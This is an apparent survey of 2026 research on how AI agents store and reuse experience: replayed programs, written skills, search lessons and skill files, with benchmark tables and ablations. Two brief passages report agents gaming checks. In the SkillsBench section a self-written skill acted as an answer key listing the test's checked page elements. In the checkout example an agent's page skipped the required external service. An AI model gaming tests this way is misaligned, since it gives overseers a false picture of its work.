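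The WebArena tasks involve finding information, such as the best-selling product of a given year. The test rejected about 83% of the programs for these tasks, so the original version of PreAct had no program to run the second time in those cases. Li changed it to call the full agent instead, which raised the second-run average from 2.0 to 6.25 tasks. Muscle-Mem, a system that replays recorded actions without checking the screen and calls the agent when a replay fails, also averaged 6.25.

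### Speed, and what made little difference

Successful replays on WebArena were 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task again, and replays on Android took seconds. These figures apply only when a suitable program exists. On WebArena, where most programs failed the test, the version that calls the full agent used about 65,000 tokens on the second run, up from about 50,000 on the first.

The test also added 162% to the time a first solution took on Android and 217% on OSWorld. A replay can save at most the time of one solution, so by these figures a program needs at least two repeats on Android and three on OSWorld before it saves any time overall. Li, however, expects the first repeat to make up the added time.

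Several components had little effect:

- *Choosing a program.* A simple comparison of embeddings, with a tuned threshold, found the right kind of program for every test request. The language model that PreAct uses by default did so for 75.6%, and otherwise picked nothing.
- *Prompts and safeguards.* The Android agent used its original prompt without additions. Hand-written safeguards, such as a double tap before typing, changed its second-run average by only 0.4 tasks.
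- *The model that writes the programs.* With Gemini 3 Flash instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test rejected 89% of WebArena programs instead of 83%.

Even the screen checks during replay had only a small measured effect. Over three pairs of Android runs, the agent solved an average of 0.67 more tasks with the checks than with a script that ran without them. Li points out that short benchmark tasks rarely produce the surprises that the checks are meant to catch.

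### Skill-Pro: a test for written procedures

A procedure written in words has no fixed sequence of actions to rerun. *Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), first presented as *ProcMEM*, instead tests written skills against records of old runs. Each skill has an activation condition, a procedure and a termination condition. One skill for the code-guessing game Mastermind applies at the start, before the player has any feedback. Its procedure is to list the possibilities and make the guess that would narrow them down most. The skill ends when the feedback arrives, and the agent then selects another.

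After a batch of games, a model suggests changes to the skill's three parts and writes several revised versions. The system scores each version by how it would change the probability of the actions the agent took in those games:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \text{new skill})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \text{old skill})}, \qquad J = \text{mean}_t \, \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

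*a<sub>t</sub>* is the action in situation *s<sub>t</sub>*, and π is the probability the model gives it with the skill in its prompt. The advantage *A<sub>t</sub>* is positive if the rewards from that point on were above a running average, and negative if they were below it. A revision therefore scores well if it makes successful actions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The clipping limits the credit for large changes in probability. The version with the highest score *J* enters the store if that score is above zero.

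This method needs no new actions in the environment, but it only estimates whether a skill improves behaviour. A revision that changed nothing would have a ratio of 1 at every step and would still pass if the games in the batch had gone better than the running average.

The gate nevertheless made a large difference in Mastermind. The full system's average score was 0.606, compared with 0.453 when Mi and colleagues let every revision into the store. The ungated score was lower than the 0.482 achieved with the initial skills, though higher than the 0.388 achieved without skills. On unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, Skill-Pro succeeded 90.9% of the time and Agent Workflow Memory 90.0%. Skill-Pro's lead was larger on the training tasks (90% to 70%).

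Mi and colleagues also report that agents reused Skill-Pro's memory far more often than other memories. In Mastermind, the reuse rate was 92.5%, compared with at most 35% for the other memories, and Skill-Pro's entire memory used only 816 tokens. But a skill for the start of a game fits every game, so a high reuse rate does not show that the skill is useful.

### Continual-ARC: puzzles with a feedback budget

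Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, measure a memory's usefulness by how much it reduces the feedback the agent needs. They use ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule, such as tiling copies of the input, turns one grid of coloured cells into another. The main experiment has 25 tasks, each with its own rule. Each task appears eight times with a new input, often after the agent has worked on other tasks. A label identifies the task, so the agent can look up what it stored earlier, but an old answer will not fit the new input.

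The agent starts each puzzle in a fresh conversation with no examples. It can request up to eight demonstrations, which are pairs of input and output grids, and submit answers until one is correct or eight are wrong. Each demonstration or wrong answer uses one unit of a 16-unit budget, and an unsolved puzzle counts as all 16. An agent that requests two demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before the right one uses 3 units, or about 19% of the budget.

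Lenton and colleagues compare each agent with the same agent after they wipe its memory before every puzzle. If the two use average shares *U* and *U*<sub>0</sub> of the budget, the share saved by memory is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

After 200 puzzles, they freeze the memory and measure *S* on 100 new puzzles from the familiar tasks and 100 from unfamiliar ones.

### General advice and programs for each task

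The team tested three publicly available harnesses, prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model. The team explained in the instructions that tasks would return with new inputs and that demonstrations had a cost. With memory switched on but no further guidance, none of the harnesses saved a measurable share of the budget.

The reasons differed between agents. Hermes-agent loaded stored skills on 524 of 525 returns to a task, across three levels of reasoning effort. But the skills mostly held general advice on method, which did not reduce the cost. With memory, the agent also ran code less often, about twice per puzzle at high effort instead of eight times. Prime-agent passes a memory on to later sessions only if the model marks it as global, and GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions. Openclaw never moved a memory into the file that every session reads.

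Some of prime-agent's memory tools had failed to load, and the team had not configured openclaw's memory search. In partial reruns with these problems fixed, neither harness clearly improved.

Lenton and colleagues then gave the harnesses more explicit instructions. The table shows how many percentage points of the budget each saved at high reasoning effort, compared with the same harness without memory or extra instructions.

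| Instruction | prime-agent | hermes-agent | openclaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | −1.7 | 0.1 |
| Save anything that could help with this task | 6.6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Write and test a program, with memory wiped each time | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Write and test a program, and keep one per task | 12.4 | 10.9 | 14.3 |

The third row shows the effect of working with programs that the agent cannot keep. Keeping them saved a further 10 to 13 points. On the final test with familiar tasks, the harnesses that kept programs used 62% to 72% less of the budget than they did without memory.

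The general instruction to save useful material did little for openclaw because the agent rarely read its notes. At high effort it saved 84 notes, 50 of them named after a task. In its surviving log, it returned to a task 131 times but opened a note for that task only once. The instruction to keep programs also named the folder to keep them in and told the agent to look there first.

Text about a specific task can help if it reaches the model. With a different model, GLM-5.3 Flash, prime-agent stored a written rule for each of the 25 tasks. But the harness showed only six entries at the start of a puzzle, and it selected them before the task was known. The agent used 10.6% of the budget on the 40 returns where the right rule was shown, and 23.7% on the 114 where the rule was stored but not shown. The puzzles in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the rule may not explain the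 whole gap.

Even when the agent could see the right rule, it requested nearly one demonstration per puzzle. Lenton and colleagues explain that a model has to trust a written rule and apply it correctly, and if the rule includes advice to confirm it first, the agent uses the demonstration the rule was meant to save. A program that has already reproduced the demonstrations can calculate the answer directly.

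The agent still has to find the program and run it. With access to programs that GLM had written, the small model Qwen3.5-9B saved only 1% of the budget when it wasn't told to look for them, 34% when it was, and 64% when its prompt included every saved file. In two puzzles, Qwen opened a correct program but made a mistake copying the grid into it.

### When a program can replace text

A program works best when the same task returns with different values. Downloading each month's invoices from a supplier's website is a good example for the laboratory agent because the steps stay the same, a second download does no harm, and the agent can check that the files have arrived. After a few repeats, the program should save more work than it took to test, unless the supplier redesigns its website.

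Neither system showed a benefit on tasks new to the agent. The guided harnesses in Continual-ARC produced no measurable savings on unfamiliar puzzles. Lenton and colleagues asked GLM to build its programs from small functions that other tasks could share, but only one of the 75 functions it stored appeared in more than one program. A ready-made library of 131 functions did not help either. By contrast, Qwen used 29% less of the budget on unfamiliar puzzles after training that changed its weights.

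Stored programs can also lower the agent's success rate. Li took programs from six OSWorld tasks and tested the agent on 30 others. The agent solved 16.7 on average over three runs, compared with about 20 in a single run without the programs. In one case, PreAct selected a Chrome browser program for a task in the email client Thunderbird because both descriptions contained "open" and "message".

Tasks with irreversible effects need a different test. PreAct would verify a program for ordering gloves by placing a second order, and it would likewise repeat an email or a payment. Li suggests testing the program in an isolated copy of the system, or using a check that only reads the final state. The laboratory agent could look for the order in its purchase history, but that would confirm only the original purchase, not that the program can repeat it. Choosing between three offers is even harder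 to turn into a program, because the best choice may depend on delivery times, quality and what the laboratory needs that week. Written advice leaves that choice to the model.

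## Search rules for research agents: APEx and R²-Mem

Each new research question usually needs different searches and has a different answer, but an agent faces the same kinds of decisions each time: what to ask, where to look, whether the evidence is enough and when to stop. APEx and R²-Mem store advice about these decisions. In their developers' tests, both made answers more accurate, and R²-Mem also shortened the searches. A third system, CAVE-Mem, limits when stored experience may change an answer. Its developer reran R²-Mem and found a much smaller benefit.

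### Decisions during a search

In each round, a research agent either calls one or more tools or submits its answer (*Seer*, 2026). According to *Explore Before Committing* (2026), agents often follow one promising direction before comparing it with the alternatives, and their later searches tend to reinforce that choice. Agents also repeatedly retrieve documents they have already found. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 run records in which every search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new on the second search, but only 3.9 were new from the eighth onward.

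Many agents also stop too late. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, found that most rounds contributed little or nothing to the final result. They added a controller that tracks how much new material the searches bring in and how much of the question it covers. Across a range of agents, the controller cut the number of searches by 14 on average and raised accuracy by 3%. Written advice may be less effective than a controller. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), telling the small model Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but its stopping point had little to do with the evidence it had found.

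A search rule can apply to questions the agent has never seen, much as a rule for choosing the next machine-learning experiment can apply to a new dataset. A stored answer helps only if the same question comes up again and the answer is still correct. Following a search rule can change which queries and sources the agent tries, how many searches or tokens it uses, and what answer it gives.

*Search-E1* (2026) gives an example in which further training changed what a model searched for but not how many searches it made. The question was when the father of Alexander of Masovia, a medieval duke's son, died. An early version of the model searched for the father's date of death without using his name, then for Alexander's own death. It answered incorrectly, although the first result had named the father as Siemowit IV. After further training, the model first looked up who the father was, then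 searched for Siemowit's date of death. Training stored this lesson in the model's weights, but someone could also write it as a rule: "If the question describes a person without naming them, find the name before searching for the fact."

### The case against long stores of past text

*Memory Intelligence Agent* (Qiao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents need to know how earlier runs reached their results, while most memory systems store the results themselves. Long stretches of old text can distract the model from the current question, and irrelevant passages add noise. The store also becomes slower to search as it grows.

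Qiao and colleagues' system, MIA, compresses each run into a short numbered summary of its steps. When several attempts at a question succeed, it keeps the shortest, along with one failed attempt chosen at random. A planner model reads similar successes and failures and writes a search plan, which an executor model carries out. They compared MIA with other memory systems, using the same 7-billion-parameter model for the searches. The table averages their accuracy figures over seven benchmarks with images and four with text only.

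| Memory | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.2% |
| Retrieved past runs | 43.0% | 39.2% |
| Mem0 (extracted notes) | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.3% | 42.7% |
| ExpeL | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| MIA | 53.6% | 53.5% |

Agents did worse on average with the three memories that put stored context directly into the prompt than with no memory, although all three helped on GAIA, a set of hard questions for general assistants. Memories that hold general guidance did better.

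MIA's lead is weaker evidence for memory than it seems, because the system also trains its models and keeps updating the planner's weights during the test. Tests of individual components separate some of these effects. Giving MIA's memory directly to the executor changed average accuracy by less than one point on both the image and text benchmarks. Giving it to an untrained planner raised accuracy by 3.5 points on the image benchmarks and 4.2 on the text benchmarks. A planner without memory raised it by 2.6 and 3.4 points, so most of the improvement at this stage came from having a plan.

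The argument also does not hold for every kind of task. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared ReasoningBank, Memp and other systems with a simple method that puts the most similar past runs in the prompt. On web tasks, distilled workflows and strategies could beat the full runs. On tasks that require software tools, several of the memory systems did worse than the full runs, which may contain exact details that a summary leaves out.

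### How APEx turns past questions into a plan

APEx (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on MIA's division between planner and executor by adding a third model, the Distiller, which combines memories of individual questions into a skill document for each category. The system works in six steps.

1. *Sort the question.* APEx assigns it to a group according to its category and whether it comes with an image.
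2. *Store the run.* A memory holds the question, a summary of the steps, a label of correct or incorrect, and a win rate, which is the share of later uses that ended in success.
3. *Write the skill document.* The Distiller reads the memories in a group and lists recommended steps and known pitfalls. When new runs arrive, it can revise the document, create a new one or leave things as they are. Its instructions are to keep steps that successful runs support and to change only those connected with a failure.
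4. *Retrieve.* For a new question, the system selects the group's skill document and the highest-ranked memories, choosing successes and failures separately.
5. *Plan.* The planner turns this material into a list of search steps. Its prompt forbids it to give the answer or any other factual information.
6. *Search and review.* The executor follows the plan. The planner then examines the run and may write one further plan, with instructions not to repeat completed searches.

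As an invented example, a skill document for questions like the one about Alexander's father might recommend finding the father's name and then searching for the date of his death. It might list copying the date from Alexander's own page as a pitfall. The plan could include the step of identifying the father but not his name, so an old or mistaken fact in memory should not reach the executor through the plan.

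Two scores control the retrieval:

$$f = \alpha\,\text{sim} + (1-\alpha)\,w, \qquad \gamma = W \cdot \min\left(\frac{n}{10},\,1\right)$$

The score *f* ranks a memory by its similarity to the new question and its win rate *w*, and α sets the balance between them. A memory that has often preceded wrong answers therefore ranks lower. The score γ measures confidence in a skill document from the number of memories behind it, *n*, and the share of them that are correct, *W*. The planner receives the document if γ is above 0.1. In a group of up to ten memories, γ is the number of correct ones divided by ten, so two correct memories are enough. This low threshold mainly keeps out documents written almost entirely from failures.

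During testing, APEx has no correct answers to use in labeling its memories, so it uses four model judges. Three examine the reasoning, the supporting evidence and the completeness of the answer, and the fourth decides whether the answer is correct. Memory labeled by model judges can lower accuracy, as Qiao and colleagues observed in MIA. With such labels, adding memory to an 8-billion-parameter planner lowered accuracy on LiveVQA, a set of questions about images, from 36.5% to 28.5%, although it raised accuracy on 2Wiki, a set of text questions that require several Wikipedia articles, from 64.2% to 66.9%.

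### What APEx's memories and skills contribute

Over seven benchmarks, APEx averaged 64.4%, compared with 61.4% for MIA and 57.2% for ExpeL. Ding and colleagues also report a lead of 14.7 points over GPT-5.4, but that model answered without search tools, so the comparison says little about memory. Removing parts of the planner's material is more informative. On four of the benchmarks, the results were:

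| Material given to the planner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skill document and single memories | 69.5% |
| Skill document only | 67.7% |
| Single memories only | 66.4% |
| Neither | 59.4% |

Either kind of material alone provides most of the benefit, and adding the other adds only two or three points. The full ten-point gap may overstate the value of stored experience, because Ding and colleagues had trained the planner to work with skills and memories in its prompt. A planner trained without them might have scored higher than 59.4%. Like MIA, APEx updates the planner's weights during the test. Without these updates, accuracy fell by 4.2 points even with all the stored text in place.

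Skill documents also reduce token use. On two benchmarks, the version without single memories put 45.6% fewer memory tokens in the prompt than MIA and used 36.8% fewer tokens in total, and its accuracy was 1.7 points higher. The plans were meant to change the search path, but Ding and colleagues report only accuracy and token use, not the number of searches, so the savings could come from shorter prompts alone.

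Text lessons can also improve web search without changing the model's weights. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) drew lessons from repeated attempts and added them to the prompt of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The model then scored 67.8% on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that require navigating websites, and outperformed the same model with a standard prompt. The method seemed to depend on a model that already reasons and uses tools well.

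### Scoring the steps of a search: R²-Mem

*R²-Mem* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws lessons from individual steps, because a label for a whole run does not show which steps were good. Its agent searches long stored texts, such as months of conversation or an entire book, not the web.

Each round of the agent's search has three parts. In planning, the agent lists the information it needs and chooses whether to search by keyword, by meaning or by page. It then searches and adds what it finds to its notes. In reflection, it decides whether the notes answer the question and, if not, writes a new query. R²-Mem scores the planning and the reflection but not the search, because the plan largely determines what the search returns.

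To collect lessons, Wang and colleagues first run the agent without any stored experience on a small share of the data. GPT-4o then examines each step, with the correct answer in view, and awards up to three points on each of four criteria:

| Part of the round | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Planning | Covers the information needed; avoids duplicates; chooses suitable search tools; is efficient |
| Reflection | Judges correctly whether the evidence suffices; stops once it does; writes a useful next query; recognises an incomplete answer |

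A smaller model turns steps that score more than ten points into lessons to follow, and steps that score fewer than five into lessons that correct the mistake. The system discards the other steps. Each lesson has an "if" part that describes a type of situation and a "then" part that recommends an action.

One planning lesson came from a question about how long Caroline had known her current friends. The agent had planned separate searches for several events. The resulting rule is that when a question asks how long a relationship has lasted, the agent should search for the time span itself, by both keyword and meaning. A reflection lesson came from a question about the date of a charity race, which the agent's notes dated only as "last Saturday". The resulting rule is to treat a vague or relative description as insufficient when the question asks for an exact detail, and to use the description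 as a clue for the next search.

The harness retrieves planning lessons by comparing the current query with past ones. For reflection lessons, it also includes the notes so far in the comparison, so it can retrieve a lesson about vague dates when the notes contain a vague date.

### Effects on answers and search rounds

Wang and colleagues compared R²-Mem with GAM, the same kind of search agent without stored experience. Their main test was LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. They collected lessons from one conversation and tested on nine others. F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

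| Model | F1, GAM | F1, R²-Mem | Rounds, GAM | Rounds, R²-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.0 | 39.2 | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.8 | 51.4 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0 | 55.4 | 1.55 | 1.47 |

Answers improved and searches became shorter with all three models. Both effects shrank as the model became more capable, and the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, saved less than a tenth of a search round per question. Scoring the steps and writing the lessons took between 0.5 and 0.6 million tokens. The two smaller models saved about that many tokens in a single later conversation, but the largest needed more than four conversations to do so.

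Turning scored steps into rules had a large effect. When the system retrieved the steps themselves, the 7-billion-parameter model took 1.88 rounds, slightly more than without experience, and its F1 on questions about time was 32.7, compared with 46.8 with rules. This supports Qiao and colleagues' case against storing raw text. Lessons from low-scored steps alone did better than lessons from high-scored steps alone in all four question categories, by one to two points, with nearly the same number of rounds.

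Scoring the steps does not require GPT-4o. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored its own steps, F1 fell only from 51.4 to 49.8, still well above GAM. In both cases, however, the scoring prompt includes the correct answer, which an agent doing real research would not have.

The benefit also depended on how much text there was to search. On HotpotQA questions with 56,000 tokens of documents, the same model's F1 rose from 44.5 to 51.5, but with 448,000 tokens it stayed at about 44.7.

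### CAVE-Mem: deciding whether experience may change an answer

A lesson can suit the topic of a question and still lead to a worse answer. Advice to keep answers short works for "Where did they meet?" but may remove the explanation from an answer to "Why did they leave?" Advice to prefer the latest event helps with questions about someone's current job but misleads on questions about their job in 2022. Li (2026) argues in *CAVE-Mem* that a memory should store each lesson with the conditions for using it.

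CAVE-Mem lets the agent finish its search and write an answer first. It then considers changes that stored experience suggests, such as restoring an exact date that the agent's summary left out. A change has to pass four checks:

- The type of change suits the material, which may be dialogue, a collection of facts or a story.
- The new answer has the form the question asks for, such as a date, a number or a reason.
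- The retrieved evidence supports it, and it does not drop a necessary detail.
- Changes of this type improved answers in other conversations.

If any check fails, the agent keeps its original answer. These checks compare a lesson with the current question, whereas other systems compare the lesson with the run it came from. The gate runs after the search ends, so it can change the answer but not the search path or the number of searches.

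Li reran GAM and R²-Mem for comparison. The table gives F1 scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the model unless another is named.

| Test | GAM, no experience | R²-Mem | CAVE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.4 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 43.2 | 46.6 |
| LoCoMo, Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| NarrativeQA (books and scripts) | 38.7 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| HotpotQA, 56,000 tokens | 64.1 | 62.7 | 66.2 |
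| HotpotQA, 224,000 tokens | 60.2 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| HotpotQA, 448,000 tokens | 59.4 | 61.7 | 61.9 |

R²-Mem scored below the agent without experience in four of Li's seven tests. The results differed most from the original ones for Qwen2.5-7B on LoCoMo. Li used the same nine conversations and obtained a similar score for GAM, but R²-Mem lost 1.6 points, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured a gain of 5.6. Questions about time make up about a fifth of the total but account for a little under half of this difference. R²-Mem scored 27.7 on them in the rerun and 46.8 originally. Li replaced some of the retrieval software, which may explain part of the difference. Until someone repeats the comparison with the original code, R²-Mem's accuracy gains look less secure than the first results suggested.

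These averages do not show how often unrestricted reuse turned right answers wrong, and Li reports no Regression rate. Chance alone can make such a rate sizeable. Lee and colleagues, testing other tasks, measured a Regression rate of 9.7% when the agent ran again without memory.

The gate itself rarely intervened outside LoCoMo. On NarrativeQA it changed 16 of 300 answers, which raised F1 from 38.7 to 39.4. On LoCoMo, the largest early improvement came from matching the form of the answer to the question. This gain may reflect better wording as much as better facts, since F1 rewards answers that use the same words as the reference.

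On HotpotQA with 56,000 tokens, CAVE-Mem scored 2.2 points above GAM even though the gate changed no answers, so the checks cannot have produced that lead. Differences of one or two points on this set of 128 questions, including those between GAM and R²-Mem, may therefore not result from stored experience.

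## Skill files written by people and by agents: SkillsBench and a paired-run study

A lesson or search rule usually takes a few sentences, while a skill file is a folder containing a whole procedure and any scripts and reference documents it needs. Different agents can load the same folder. In tests, skills written by human experts raise agents' success rates considerably. Skills that an agent writes before trying a task bring little or no benefit and sometimes lower its success rate. Agents can write useful skills from records of real runs if some of those runs succeeded, and with detailed feedback they have written skills that outperformed human-written ones.

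### What a skill file contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing at least a SKILL.md file, which holds metadata and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, documentation and templates. The agent loads these parts in stages. According to Anthropic, the agent puts only the name and description of every installed skill into its prompt at startup. The table shows an invented skill for the laboratory agent.

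| Part | When the model reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | At the start of every session | "order-lab-supplies: buys supplies from approved suppliers. Use for any purchase request." |
| Instructions | When it judges the skill useful for the task | "Compare three offers and check stock. After a payment timeout, check the order history before trying again." |
| Script | When the instructions call for it | A program that adds tax and delivery to each offer |
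| Reference document | When it needs the details | A list of project codes |

Staged loading keeps the prompt short even with many skills installed, but an agent that does not recognise a skill's description as relevant never reads its instructions. A single skill can combine a workflow, craft knowledge, failure patterns and runnable programs.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, though some may appear in more than one. Most are short texts. The median instruction file has about 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the folders they could download contain only an instruction file. The average skill scored 6.2 on a 12-point quality scale.

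### Human-written and self-written skills in SkillsBench

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each task runs in an isolated environment, and a program checks the result. Human contributors supplied skills for whole classes of problems. Reviewers rejected any skill that revealed a task's file names, commands or expected output. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find them itself.

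Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. One of the largest gains came on a task about flood risk at river stations. Without a skill, agents improvised their statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the distribution American government hydrologists use and the exact function calls, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

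For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues added a third condition in which the agent used skills it had written itself:

| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

In the revised version of *SkillsBench*, self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-written ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. The first version, from February 2026, tested seven combinations on 86 tasks. Human-written skills added 16.2 points in that version, and self-written ones had no benefit on average. Engineer's Codex, in *AI-Generated Agent Skills Are Pointless*, gives the effect of self-written skills as −1.3 points. The tasks and models changed between the versions, so the larger loss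 in the revision does not mean that agents have become worse at writing skills.

Li and colleagues measured the gains from human-written skills under favourable conditions. They chose skills from the top quarter by quality, and reviewers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The gains would probably be smaller for ordinary skills and tasks.

Even so, average results fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, and others led the agent to a tool it could not debug. Tasks with shorter instruction files gained about 20 points on average, while the five tasks with the longest files gained 0.7. Length may not be the cause, because the short and long files belonged to different tasks.

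### What "self-generated" meant

In SkillsBench, agents wrote their own skills before any attempt at the task. In a first session, an agent read the task and explored its environment, with instructions to write a skill and not to solve the task. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only that skill. The first agent wrote down what it expected to be useful, with no attempt, error or score to learn from. The SkillsBench result for these skills does not apply to systems such as ReasoningBank and Memp, which write their lessons after a run, when the record contains information that the model did not have before.

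It is less clear why agents did worse with self-written skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined a small set of runs with unusually large differences between conditions. Of the 12 records from Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 contain no mention of the skill. This could explain why the skills did not help, but not why results got worse, since an agent that ignores a skill should do as well as one without it. Missing runs could account for at most about three points of the loss.

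With Claude Code, the two sessions shared one environment, and the first could use up the effort meant for the second. On one task, the first agent produced a correct 3D file while preparing its skill, but saved the file in a temporary folder because that agent was not supposed to solve the task. The run ended before the second agent produced anything.

Some skills also contained mistakes stated as fact. One stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script that converted the units. The agents ran the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against this assumption, although Li and colleagues later changed the test to also accept millimetres. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact page elements the test would check, so it worked as an answer key for that one task.

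### The same runs as workflow memory or as a skill

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, tested skills distilled from real runs. They also isolated the effect of the format by packaging the same run records in two ways:

1. They chose tasks that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and collected records of both outcomes.
2. For each task, they selected five records in a fixed mixture, from five successes to five failures.
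3. They cleaned the records and added them to the task instructions. They call this version workflow memory. It stays closer to the original runs than the abstract routines of Agent Workflow Memory.
4. A model turned the same material into one skill file, with conditions for use, steps, common failures and a final check. Its instructions were to leave out file paths and data specific to the task.
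5. The agent attempted each task five times with either version, and five times without memory.

Because the agent returned to the tasks that the records came from, the experiment measures help with repeated work and not with new tasks.

One row of the main results covers Codex using GPT-5.3-Codex and memories made from five successful runs. Terminal-Bench 2 and Terminal-Bench Pro are collections of command-line tasks.

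| Benchmark | No memory | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 44.5% | 75.5% |
| SkillsBench | 50.8% | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 73.3% | 74.5% |

On Terminal-Bench 2, the agent made 155 attempts in each condition. It succeeded in 92 without memory, 69 when it read records of successful runs as workflows, and 117 when it read them as a skill. On Terminal-Bench Pro, however, both formats helped by about 20 points.

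The mix of successes and failures mattered at least as much as the format. The next table shows results averaged over the three benchmarks and two agents. The second agent is Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without memory, the average was 53.0%.

| Source runs | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 56.8% | 73.8% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 60.2% | 68.3% |
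| 2 successes, 3 failures | 58.0% | 65.7% |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| 5 failures | 46.2% | 45.7% |

Skills helped on average even when only one of the five runs they were made from had succeeded. With skills made only from failed runs, both agents scored lower on every benchmark than they did without memory. An agent can learn what to avoid from a failed run, but the run doesn't contain a complete procedure that worked.

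The model that writes the skill also needs to know which runs succeeded. When Jiang and colleagues removed the success and failure labels from a mixture of three successful runs and two failed ones, Gemini's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 dropped from 74.6% to 40.0%. Those labels came from the benchmarks' own tests. An agent that has to judge its own runs, as ReasoningBank does, will mislabel some of them.

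For a closer comparison, the team took one run from each condition for every task and mixture, which gave 528 sets of three. The agent succeeded in 61.9% of the runs with a skill, 59.1% without memory and 55.9% with workflow memory. Skills beat workflow memory by 6.06 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.4. They beat no memory by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Each task appears six times in this sample, once per mixture, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

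Short text alone does not explain the advantage of skills. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, Gemini succeeded in 50.0% of attempts without memory and 47.7% with a short plan based on the task instructions. Its success rate was 59.2% with a template that told it to define and run tests first, 62.3% with workflow memory and 79.2% with the skill. On tasks with complete records, skills required about 22% more tokens than workflow memory.

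### Steadier procedure or new facts

Jiang and colleagues also examined how skills changed the agent's behaviour. A model compared the three runs in each set and classified the main way the skill had affected the outcome. It classified 65.7% of cases as "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps, a checklist or a plan for testing. It classified only 4.5% as cases where the skill had supplied a fact the agent lacked. The remaining cases include warnings the agent heeded, skills it did not use and skills that misled it.

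One task required the agent to speed up the checkout page of an online shop. The page had to respond in under 800 milliseconds and still get its data from an external service.

- Without memory, the page responded in 7 milliseconds and failed the check that it had really contacted the service.
- With workflow memory, the page requested the user's account and the shop's settings together, but waited for both before requesting the user's profile. It took 915 milliseconds.
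- The skill advised starting each request as soon as the data it depended on had arrived. The agent requested the profile once it had the account, without waiting for the settings. The page took about 712 milliseconds and passed every test.

Skills helped most with routine mistakes. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without memory to 1.7% with workflow memory and 0.2% with a skill. Faulty algorithms were about as common with a skill (7.4%) as without memory (8.3%). Each format also caused its own problems. The agent ran out of time in 10.6% of runs with workflow memory and 4.4% with a skill, perhaps because workflow memory made it read through old detours and debugging. In 10.0% of runs with a skill, the main fault was that the agent ignored the guidance or applied it where it did not fit.

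The small share for facts may not hold for skills in general. The labels are a model's judgement, and the skills came from the agent's own runs on the same tasks, so they could contain only what the agent already knew or had found out. A human expert can add something the agent would not have found, as in the flood-risk skill.

### Knowledge and calculation in finance

In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) wrote skills that combined documents with tested calculation tools, then gave agents the documents alone, the tools alone or both. Their benchmark has 12 kinds of financial task, such as building a portfolio within set limits or estimating losses in a market crash. The table shows average scores for eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

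| Material | All tasks | Naming a portfolio's risks | Estimating crash losses | Building a portfolio within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.148 |
| Documents | 0.422 | 0.382 | 0.086 | 0.176 |
| Tools | 0.561 | 0.029 | 0.469 | 0.629 |
| Both | 0.528 | 0.332 | 0.281 | 0.505 |

On a 100-point scale, documents added 5.6 points, tools 19.5 and the full package 16.2. The package did worse than the tools alone partly because the agent had only 12 turns per task and spent some of them finding and reading documents. Agents with the full package also had to call the tools less directly, which may explain some of the difference.

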